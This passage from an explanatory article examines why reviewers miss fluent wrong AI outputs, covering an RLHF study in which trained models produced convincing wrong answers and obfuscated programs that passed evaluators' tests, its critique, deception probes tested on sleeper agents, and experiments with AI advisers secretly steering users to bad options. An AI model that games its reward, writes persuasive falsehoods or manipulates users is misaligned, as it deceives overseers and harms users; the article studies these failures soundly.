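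The trained model was also more consistent. The starting model sometimes argued for one answer at length and then chose the other, which any attentive reader would notice. The trained model stuck to its answer, and its logical mistakes were harder to find. In one case, it described a chain of causes in which one step did not follow from the last, and the evaluator praised its "reasonable logic". The researchers gave examples of these patterns but did not count them, so it is unclear how common each one was.

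For programs, the researchers measured some of the changes. Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions, the small named units that programmers divide their work into, and more complicated branching than those from the starting model. Evaluators usually began by looking for lines likely to fail on unusual inputs, such as a reference to an item beyond the end of a list, but the trained model wrote fewer of these. Since the evaluators could neither follow the program nor find a familiar mistake, they ran three to five tests. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test, whereas those from the trained model could pass them all.

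### A wrong program that passed five tests

One of the programming problems describes a queue at a cinema. A ticket costs 25 roubles, each customer has a single note worth 25, 50 or 100, and the clerk starts with no money. The program has to print YES if the clerk can serve everyone in order and give the right change, and NO otherwise. A customer who pays with a 50 needs 25 back, and one who pays with a 100 needs 75, which the clerk can make up from a 50 and a 25 or from three 25s. A correct program therefore has to track how many 25s and 50s the clerk holds.

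The starting model's program tried to make change from the notes of the one or two customers directly ahead. Evaluators quickly saw that this fails at the front of the queue, where nobody is ahead.

The trained model's program looks more sensible. It prints NO if the first customer does not have a 25. Otherwise it goes along the queue and keeps a count of 25s, adding one when a customer pays with a 25 and subtracting one when a customer pays with a 50. If a customer needs change and the count is zero, it prints NO. These steps are right, and the program gives the correct answer for any queue without a 100-rouble note.

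The mistake is in how it handles a 100. The program subtracts a single 25, as if the customer needed only 25 roubles back, and it never counts the 50s at all. In place of the missing calculation it has conditions about which notes the previous two customers used. These look like careful treatment of special cases but have little to do with whether the clerk can make up 75 roubles. Working through the program by hand for a few short queues gives these results:

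| Notes in the queue | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 50 | YES | YES |
| 25, 50, 50 | NO | NO |
| 50, 25 | NO | NO |
| 25, 100 | NO | YES |
| 25, 50, 25, 100 | YES | NO |

In the fourth queue, the clerk has 25 roubles and owes 75 in change, but the program approves the sale. In the last queue, the clerk has a 50 and a 25, exactly the change required, but the program rejects the sale because the customer two places ahead did not pay with a 25.

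In the experiment, this program passed all five tests that an evaluator wrote for it. A simple test with two customers can expose the fault, but to find that test, the evaluator would have had to work out what a correct program must keep track of and compare that with what this one does.

The same thing happened with programs that were plainly worse than the starting model's. On a problem about rearranging a list of 1s and −1s, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The starting model put its faulty rule in a short function called "check", where evaluators soon found it. The trained model spread its logic over nested loops, and its program passed every test the evaluators tried. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training taught the model to anticipate such tests. That is plausible, since the training rewarded programs for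 passing two easy tests, and the evaluators also wrote easy tests.

### The model that almost always answered "B"

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally meant to build on the study by replacing the human feedback with AI feedback, but instead wrote a critique of it for ICLR Blogposts, the conference's blog track, in 2026. When they reran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model, the training score again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers, "A" for some models and "B" for others. The starting model that Wen's team had released, from before any reinforcement learning, already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which Wen's team had not known.

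A model that always answers "B" will be right about half the time if the correct answers are evenly divided between the two letters. This fits the accuracy of the original reading model, which was about 52% before the training and about 50% afterwards. The model did no better than guessing, and it wrote a confident argument for each answer.

The bias was large enough to show up in an ordinary spot check. Twenty answers from the starting model would contain about 18 Bs, whereas an unbiased model would produce 18 or more in only about one in 5,000 such samples. But a reader who took the answers one at a time could miss the bias however many they read, because a single "B" with an argument attached isn't suspicious. To see it, they would have to ignore the arguments and count the letters.

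The count led Chandna and colleagues to inspect the code, and they found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Some shortening was unavoidable, since Llama 2 can handle at most 4,096 tokens, but this limit was 8.5 times lower. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough to answer the question unambiguously. For 86% to 88% of questions, they did not. GPT-4o's assessments are reasonably reliable, since it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the whole story. Even stories without an unambiguous answer may have contained useful hints, which would help explain how correctness could improve in the control experiment, if the control used the same shortened stories.

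The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could not check whether a quotation was genuine. The task-specific reward model had also learned to predict human verdicts without the story. Such a reward model scores an invented quotation as highly as a real one that sounds equally good. A model that usually cannot find the right answer can therefore increase its reward mainly by making its answers sound right.

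Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper mentions none of this. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the list also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader could hardly have inferred the real setup.

### What happened when the critics fixed the faults

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment but gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. They switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which could take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas in the original experiment it answered first and then justified its choice. In this corrected version, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the training score, and the reward hacking disappeared.

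The critics then ran the experiment with stories missing or shortened again, while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the stories mattered for learning the task. But the reward hacking did not return, so this run does not support the critics' summary, which attributes the original hacking entirely to the missing text. Either the newer model or the different prompts had been enough to remove the hacking, but the critics did not test the two changes separately. They take the result as a sign that the original finding was fragile.

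The critics counted a run as reward hacking only if the training score rose and accuracy fell. That definition excludes a run in which the score rises while accuracy stays at 50%, even though a developer who trusted the score would be just as wrong about that run.

Besides changing the order of reasoning and answer, the new prompts told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct. They also marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and unverified if it didn't. That removes most of the benefit of inventing evidence. It is a sensible way to train a model, but many raters work without the source text or an automatic check on quotations. The corrected run shows that a well-informed reward can teach a model to be right, but it is weaker evidence about rewards based on the judgement of people who had no time to look things up.

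The replication covered one of the three set-ups. Each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days, and the critics, working with a limited academic budget, did not retrain the reading model with the task-specific reward. They expected that set-up to have the same problems because its reward model had not had access to the stories either. They also did not repeat the human study, so their argument about people is indirect. They argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before the habit can carry over to human evaluators, so without reward hacking in training there should be little to carry over.

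The critics made only some smaller checks on programming. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Because a longer program would lose its end, training may have favored dense programs, which are harder for people to read. This could account for part of the loss of readability that Wen's team measured, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

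### The original authors' reply

The two teams corresponded before the critique came out but could not agree, so the critics let the original team add a response to an online version. In it, the original team defends the flawed rewards as deliberate. They argue that real raters rarely have time to check every claim in an answer against a long article, and that a reward model without the article was meant to simulate such raters, as in earlier experiments in which weaker judges supervised stronger models. The critics reply that those earlier judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a second debater who could object.

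The original authors also say that shortening texts is common. Several popular programs for reinforcement learning do it, and while the largest AI companies can afford to train on long texts, many others cannot. Cost is a fair reason to shorten texts, but it is a weaker defense of a limit that made most of the questions unanswerable, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer.

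The sharpest disagreement is about intent. The original paper claims that misleading behaviour emerged from ordinary practice, whereas earlier studies had induced it deliberately. Critics say the set-up pushed the model so strongly towards persuasion that this study also induced the behaviour. The original researchers reply that they never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving people. They say they gave it a reward it could exploit, as many developers do by accident, and did not design the resulting effect on human evaluators. They concede that intent is a matter of degree and describe the trained models as "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology for systems that researchers build to study a problem. Many readers of the original paper would not have understood the models that way, because the paper emphasised standard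 practice.

### The training and the human verdicts

The original paper makes two claims together, and the critique affects them very differently. One is that ordinary RLHF produces outputs like these, which the experiment now supports only weakly. In the reading task, neither the model nor the reward had the information needed to favour the truth, and the result reversed in the one set-up that the critics retrained with better information. The programming result has held up better, but it comes from a single small model trained with a reward rule that the researchers wrote themselves. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive to mislead has appeared in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how often it has an effect when paid raters give the feedback, and they think the reported effects are inflated.

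*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support for this claim. It reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase on the baseline. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased the model's use of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. That result shows how often the model used such language, but not how many people reached a wrong conclusion because of it.

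The other claim is that people who did not know which model they were judging approved more of the wrong outputs from the trained one. The critique leaves this claim mostly unaffected, because the faults were in the training and do not change whether the resulting text fools its reader. Unlike the reward models, the human evaluators could see the passage. The critique also gives no reason to doubt the gold labels. It is still uncertain how far the result extends, since the evaluators had three or ten minutes and judged two kinds of task, and Wen and colleagues did not test how more skilled or less skilled people would have done.

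The result from human evaluators matters more to the question of spot checks than the dispute over what counts as ordinary training. The code withheld most of each story from a reading model, and blinded evaluators preferred the resulting answers to the earlier ones. The mistake was discovered only when another team ran the code and counted the letters.

### A detector that failed on these models

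A developer who cannot rely on reading a model's outputs might look inside the model instead. Researchers do this with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether something is wrong from the model's internal activity as it processes a text. They often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

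Wen and colleagues adapted a probe previously used on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to insert flaws into programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The original method needs only two short texts. In one, an assistant answers "yes" when asked if it is a helpful AI, and in the other it answers "no". The difference between the model's internal activity on the two texts gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the model's activity on a new output lies along it. This detected the sleeper agent's wrong programs extremely well, with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen's team added a small neural network, tried many settings and kept the best result, but the probe was hardly better than guessing on the model they had trained themselves.

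They conclude that a method which catches deliberately planted deception may miss the kind that arises by accident. Another, simpler reason may be that a probe can only find what the model represents. The sleeper agent switches between two ways of working, and the switch can leave a trace. A small model that miscounts banknotes may have no internal sign of the error, because it has not worked out the correct answer.

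Later results are mixed for cases where the model does have the truth available. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recounts that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions score 0.96 to 0.999 on other cases of strategic deception. But in one study of four models, the average score outside the probe's original subject area fell to 0.376, below chance, after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers, even though the training had never targeted the probe. The experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone* suggest that part of the problem is the choice of examples used to train the probe. In honest examples, the model's answer is always the true one, so a probe trained only on those can learn to track what the model says instead of what is true. Probes also trained on deceptive examples scored a perfect 1.000 at the model's last layer, including on a model that had learned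 through rewards to answer falsely.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents at work. The probes used the internal activity of a second model as it processed those records. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral steps, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

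## Why reviewers believe fluent wrong answers

Wen and colleagues' evaluators seem to have tried just as hard with the trained model's outputs and still approved more of the wrong ones, so carelessness is a poor explanation. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists documented that people who can't check a claim directly tend to judge it by more visible signs, such as how smoothly it reads, whether it comes with reasons and how sure the writer sounds. They also documented that people find it hard to think afresh about a question once someone has given them an answer.

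Trusting clear, confident writing is usually useful, because people who write that way about a subject often know it. Training a model on approval can break that link. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and 60% of the wrong ones read awkwardly, compared with 10% of the right ones. Then 31% of the smooth answers are wrong. If training makes the wrong answers read as smoothly as the right ones, 50% of the smooth answers are wrong. A reader who learned how much to trust smooth answers before this training will now trust them too much.

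### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, although the colour had no bearing on whether they were true. Repetition has a similar effect because a sentence is easier to take in the second time.

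Knowing the subject doesn't always help. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) had students read false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made the statements seem truer even to students who could name the kilt when asked. They knew the right answer but didn't use it. This shows that an expert can miss an error she would have corrected if asked about it. But the effects were small shifts in ratings of single sentences, so they can't explain why an evaluator accepts a page of invented evidence.

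Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, applies this "truth effect" to language models, whose text stays fluent even when the content is false, but he reports no experiment. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports an experiment in which the format of false medical information changed how credible people thought it was. Format involves more than ease of reading, though, because a chatbot's reply and a forum post also suggest different kinds of author.

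Bad prose can also protect a reader, as the garbled sentence in the starting model's answer about the alien did.

### Explanations and length as evidence

A wrong answer is more convincing when it comes with reasons, and if the reader has little at stake, even weak reasons help. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for making final-year students pass an extra exam. Students who thought the change was years away found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whatever their quality. Students who expected to take the exam themselves paid attention to quality, and extra weak arguments did not persuade them.

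The length of a language model's explanation has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. A reward model fitted to such judgements will also score longer explanations higher, so training a language model with it can produce longer explanations whether or not they contain better reasons.

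People also find misleading explanations informative. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. Across several advanced models, they found no consistent advantage for the truth, and the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Compared with participants whose model argued against the theory, those whose model argued for it rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and they trusted AI more afterwards.

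Some findings are more encouraging. Large changes in belief came more often from arguments against the conspiracy than from arguments for it, and a later correction undid the effect of the misleading conversation. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory. Costello and colleagues studied members of the public forming opinions, which is quite different from a reviewer checking an answer. But raters are asked to judge qualities like informativeness, and the misleading conversations scored higher on it in these experiments.

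### A confident tone as competence

People often judge how much others know by how sure they sound, a habit psychologists call the "confidence heuristic". Price and Stone (2004) tested it in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* by showing people the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, one of whom gave more extreme probabilities than his record justified. People tended to prefer the more extreme adviser and took his certainty as a sign of knowledge. That is a fair guess with human advisers, who often hedge when they know they are guessing, but a language model can just as easily write "certainly" when its answer is wrong.

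Evidence on whether a chatbot's tone affects users' trust is mixed. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that users trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). A personable manner weakened some of the prejudice people normally hold against machines, which they regard as lacking intuition. Giving users a way to verify the information made them more sceptical. But Kellij and Kerstholt tested 606 people and found that neither human-like wording nor stated uncertainty significantly changed their trust (2025, *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*).

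These results do not flatly contradict each other, because a chatty manner is different from a confident one, and trust in a chatbot is different from belief in a particular answer. Steyvers and colleagues studied something closer to the reviewer's problem. When they reworded explanations to match the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tone can therefore help readers judge an answer if someone ties it to accuracy. Ordinary ratings weaken that link if raters mark down hedged answers.

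### An answer seen first

Seeing an answer before forming her own also influences a reader's judgment. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though everyone could see that the number was arbitrary. A chatbot's answer is a far more reasonable starting point, so it should influence readers more.

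In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured that pull in three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analyses recorded in advance. In total, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to questions from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

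Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Randomly assigned hidden instructions told it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale either way. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those who had it consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

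The later experiments and the pooled analysis give somewhat different rates. All the rates below are for puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer.

| Experiment and condition | Followed the wrong answer | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with chatbot | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| 2, no time limit | 74.6% | 25.4% |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| 3, no incentives or feedback | 80.0% | 20.0% |
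| 3, incentives and feedback | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| All three pooled | 73.2% | 26.8% |

In the pooled analysis, people rejected the chatbot's answer in 26.8% of cases. They found the right answer in only 19.7% of cases and still got the puzzle wrong in the other 7.1%. The time limit made little difference to how often people followed bad advice, but it made their rejections less useful. Only 6.2% of the pooled cases under time pressure ended in a correct rejection.

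Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", in which a person delegates part of a task but stays in charge, as with a calculator. People's answers alone can't establish that they were in the state of mind the term describes. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people often reach on their own, so someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered.

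Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, they solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. That average includes puzzles where the person never opened the chat. If the wrong answers had no effect on those, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult the chatbot (14.3 / 0.528). This is a large effect, though smaller than the 79.8% might suggest.

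Reading the chatbot's answers also made people more confident. Average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which recorded confidence for each puzzle, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro found a more extreme result in five experiments with 3,132 people, according to PCWPlus's Hungarian news report *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People who had the AI's advice were right a third as often as people without it, and more than twice as confident.

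### How far incentives and feedback helped

It may be reasonable to follow a chatbot that is usually right, and participants in the first two experiments could not directly learn that this one was wrong half the time. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 238 of the 450 participants 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2%, against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

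Even with incentives and feedback, participants accepted most of the wrong answers. Their improvement also looks smaller when compared with their unaided performance. Every participant solved one puzzle without the chatbot. Incentives and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle from 42.4% to 64.2%, and on puzzles with wrong advice from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the ordinary condition and about 19 with incentives and feedback. People tried harder with and without the chatbot, but there is no sign that its wrong answers did less harm. One unaided puzzle per person is too little to conclude that they did more.

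Doubling the rate at which a reviewer rejects faulty outputs would be worthwhile. If 5% of outputs have a fault, it would raise the chance of catching at least one fault when reviewing twenty outputs from 18% to 35%.

Shaw and Nave tested financial incentives and feedback only in combination, and a developer doing a spot check has at most one of the two. She has good reasons to judge correctly, but nobody tells her after each output whether she did. That would require gold labels, and if she had those she would hardly need the spot check.

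Wrong advice affected some people far less than others. Participants who scored higher on fluid intelligence or enjoyed effortful thought more lost less accuracy to it, while those who trusted AI more lost more. In the second and third experiments, participants who used the chatbot at most once did about equally well whether its answers were set to be right or wrong, mostly because they didn't see those answers. This suggests that reviewers should work out their own answers before reading the model's, although the experiments did not assign anyone to do so. This is practical for a short question with a definite answer, but it would take most of the day for a 600-word reply about tax law.

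### Misleading advisers that people called helpful

Ratings of "helpful" are among the most common feedback developers collect from users. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how informative these ratings are when the adviser is working against the user. Their 233 participants faced everyday decisions, each with one good option and three bad ones. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle situations such as a quarrel with a close friend. They rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser and rated them again.

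One version of the adviser was meant to serve the user, another had a hidden aim, and a third had the hidden aim plus a list of established psychological tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a commentary on the study as published in PNAS in September 2026, describes the aim as a score in the adviser's instructions that gave 100 points if the user ended up with a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best.

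| Outcome | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Products: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Products: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Personal problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: called the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
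| Personal problems: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The figures come from the results section of the 2025 preprint. Its abstract gives the neutral adviser's share for products as 35.8%, but the difference between the advisers is large on either figure. In the published version, a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight.

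For personal problems, people called the honest adviser and the one with a hidden aim but no added psychological tactics helpful about equally often. A developer with only those ratings could not have told which adviser had the hidden aim. Adding psychological tactics did not reliably make the adviser more effective, but for products, more participants voiced suspicion of the adviser that used them. Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants whether they suspected anything, so the true share who did was probably higher.

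All the choices were hypothetical. The advisers had instructions to mislead, personality profiles of the people they were advising, and at least ten turns of conversation. RLHF gives a model no such instructions, and the advisers were trying to steer the user, not a developer reading the transcript. A developer who had a note of the best option in each scenario could have quickly seen which option the advice favored. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on users' impressions, including the ratings used in training, but weak evidence about what a reviewer would miss.

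### Doctors and fabricated abstracts

Most of these participants were members of the public or recruits from online panels and university laboratories. A recent study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which Yesil (2026) summarises in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, tested specialists on material from their own field. Twenty emergency physicians and trauma surgeons from four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the other half made deliberately false claims supported by plausible explanations.

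The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (58%). Yesil concludes that they believed false abstracts almost as often as true ones. That is a little harsh given the 20-point gap, but with so few ratings, the gap could be due to chance. The likelihood ratio measures how well the doctors told the two kinds apart, and a ratio of 1 would mean they couldn't do so at all. Its 95% range is 0.98 to 1.85.

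The doctors rejected 43% of the false claims, but they also rejected 23% of the true ones. Some of their rejections of false claims therefore probably came from general caution rather than from recognizing an error.

The doctors rated true and false abstracts about the same for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88), structure (3.23 and 3.20) and grammar (3.40 and 3.43). The abstracts they chose to act on scored higher for perceived accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar. Because the same model wrote all the abstracts, none was badly written, so the study can't show whether clumsy prose would have made the doctors more suspicious.

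The test was also hard because clinical trials do produce surprising results, and a doctor who reads only the abstract may have no way to tell a surprising finding from an invented one. Experts who can open the full paper would probably do better. A developer who reads an answer without looking up its sources is in much the same position as the doctor with only the abstract.

In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists read 60 abstracts, some written by people and some by AI, without knowing which were which. They recognised the AI-written ones 49.3% of the time, which suggests that specialists cannot use style to decide which texts need a closer look. Their task was to identify the author, not to find mistakes, since all the versions of an abstract described the same published study.

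### From these readers to developers

None of these experiments involved developers judging their own model, so how well the results apply to a spot check depends on what developers know, are trying to do and hope to find.

Developers know a great deal about language models, but a spot check can cover any subject people ask a chatbot about. An engineer who can easily spot a faulty program is still a layperson on drug interactions. In the study of health information mentioned above, familiarity with technology did not stop people from finding false AI-generated content credible. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, likewise found that non-experts had difficulty detecting fluent but wrong science from altered models. The results from ordinary participants therefore apply quite directly to developers who check outputs outside their expertise.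 On subjects they know, the evidence is the small study of doctors and Fazio's finding that people can fail to use what they know, and neither tested people who were asked to find errors.

Reviewers who look for errors ought to be harder to mislead. Petty and Cacioppo's students examined arguments more critically when the outcome mattered to them, and Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they had money at stake and feedback on their work. Many of the other participants wanted advice or a solution, which made them easier to satisfy than people checking whether an answer is right. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the puzzles were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map".

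Wen and colleagues' evaluators are a better match because their whole job was to decide whether outputs were right. They still missed most of the trained reading model's errors. Knowing that the model may be wrong is probably not enough either. *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, from Neuroscience News, describes experiments with over 2,500 people in which biased writing suggestions shifted views on subjects such as the death penalty, even when the researchers had warned participants of the bias. The parallel with error detection is loose, because no one can mark a change of attitude right or wrong.

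Developers also have a motive that paid evaluators lack, because they have often spent weeks on the new model and want it to be better than the old one. Ditto and Lopez showed in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) that people can demand more evidence for a result they dislike than for one they like. Students tested themselves for an invented enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Those who had been led to read this as bad news took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than those who had been led to read it as good news.

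A developer can easily do the same with a spot check, since it has no fixed sample. Suppose a fault occurs in 20% of outputs and she recognises it every time. A batch of five outputs will look clean 33% of the time (0.8^5). If she blames each bad batch on unlucky prompts and tries again, up to three batches in all, she will end on a clean one 70% of the time, even though she judged every output correctly. She can avoid this error by fixing the number of outputs in advance and counting all of them.

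A reviewer who wants the new model to do well may read a doubtful answer more kindly when she knows that model wrote it, which is the reason for blinding. Reviewers can also be biased against the model. A colleague who opposed the new training method may keep reading until something looks bad, and a tester whose job is to find faults may count a harmless oddity as one.

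## Why attention lapses during review

A reviewer can let an error through without believing it if she never looks closely at the part that is wrong. Someone checking a 600-word answer may read the opening carefully, skim the middle and slow down again for the conclusion. She would then miss an invented figure in the fourth paragraph, however implausible. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) mention a more familiar case, the repeated word in an email that its writer had proofread carefully.

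A second look helps more with these misses than with mistaken beliefs. In one standard laboratory task, people search for a letter T among many Ls. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that they miss 5% to 10% of the Ts even though nothing hides them. The misses are largely random, so someone who has overlooked a T is not especially likely to overlook it again. If that holds, a second look would cut a 10% miss rate to about 1%. But a reader who has noticed an error and accepted it will probably accept it again.

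Psychologists have studied lapses of attention since the Second World War, mostly in people watching instruments or searching X-rays and luggage. These jobs resemble spot checks because one person goes through many items to find the few with problems.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a plain white surface by the same distance every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step,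 and participants had to report the skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. A break restored it completely. A telephone message in the middle of a session also sharply improved accuracy, but telling people in advance to be especially alert at a certain point had no effect. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

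Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this work in *The vigilance decrement* and explain that researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, grow more reluctant to report a skip they are unsure of, or stop watching for a while. Researchers often can't tell these possibilities apart from the results of a watch. Reluctance would be a particular problem in a spot check, because a tired reviewer would notice something odd and not report it.

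The pointer's skip lasted only a moment, but a model's answer stays on the screen, so a reader whose attention drifts can reread it. Answers also vary more than the pointer's movement did. In some of the more complex tasks that the National Academies chapter covers, performance hardly declined over several hours, though people missed signals throughout. Fatigue is therefore unlikely to affect a developer much if she reads ten answers, but it may if she reads 200 in an afternoon to reduce her sampling error.

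### After the first fault

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that someone who had found one abnormality on an X-ray was more likely to overlook another. They thought the first find satisfied the reader, who then stopped looking. Misses that follow a first find account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

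Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, showed that the effect does not depend on medical images or training. In ten experiments, untrained people searched simple displays, such as Ts among Ls, that could contain more than one target. People who had found an obvious target were more likely to miss a less obvious one in the same display. But they spent about as long on displays with several targets as on displays with one, which is evidence against the idea that they had stopped searching early.

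Later eye-tracking confirmed that people rarely stop searching straight after the first find. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* therefore calls the idea that they stop early incorrect. Adamo and his co-authors are more cautious, because people who search for less time after a first find do miss more. They also discuss two other explanations for the misses. The first target may keep occupying attention and memory, or it may prime people to look for similar targets. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when these resembled the first.

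The subsequent search miss effect may be smaller than it looks. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses in dual target visual search* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) found that the usual way of calculating the effect is biased. When the researchers corrected two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer significant.

If the effect carries over to reading, a developer who spots a clumsy sentence in an answer may miss an invented source two lines below. Training that removes clumsy sentences would then make invented sources slightly easier to find, so this is the only finding about attention that suggests a more polished model is easier to review.

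### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among those who show it. The effect has proved hard to reduce.

Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied how rarity affects detection, using millions of trials from a game in which players screen luggage. Of the game's 78 prohibited items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Part of the gap may come from lack of practice, since players had seldom seen the rarest items.

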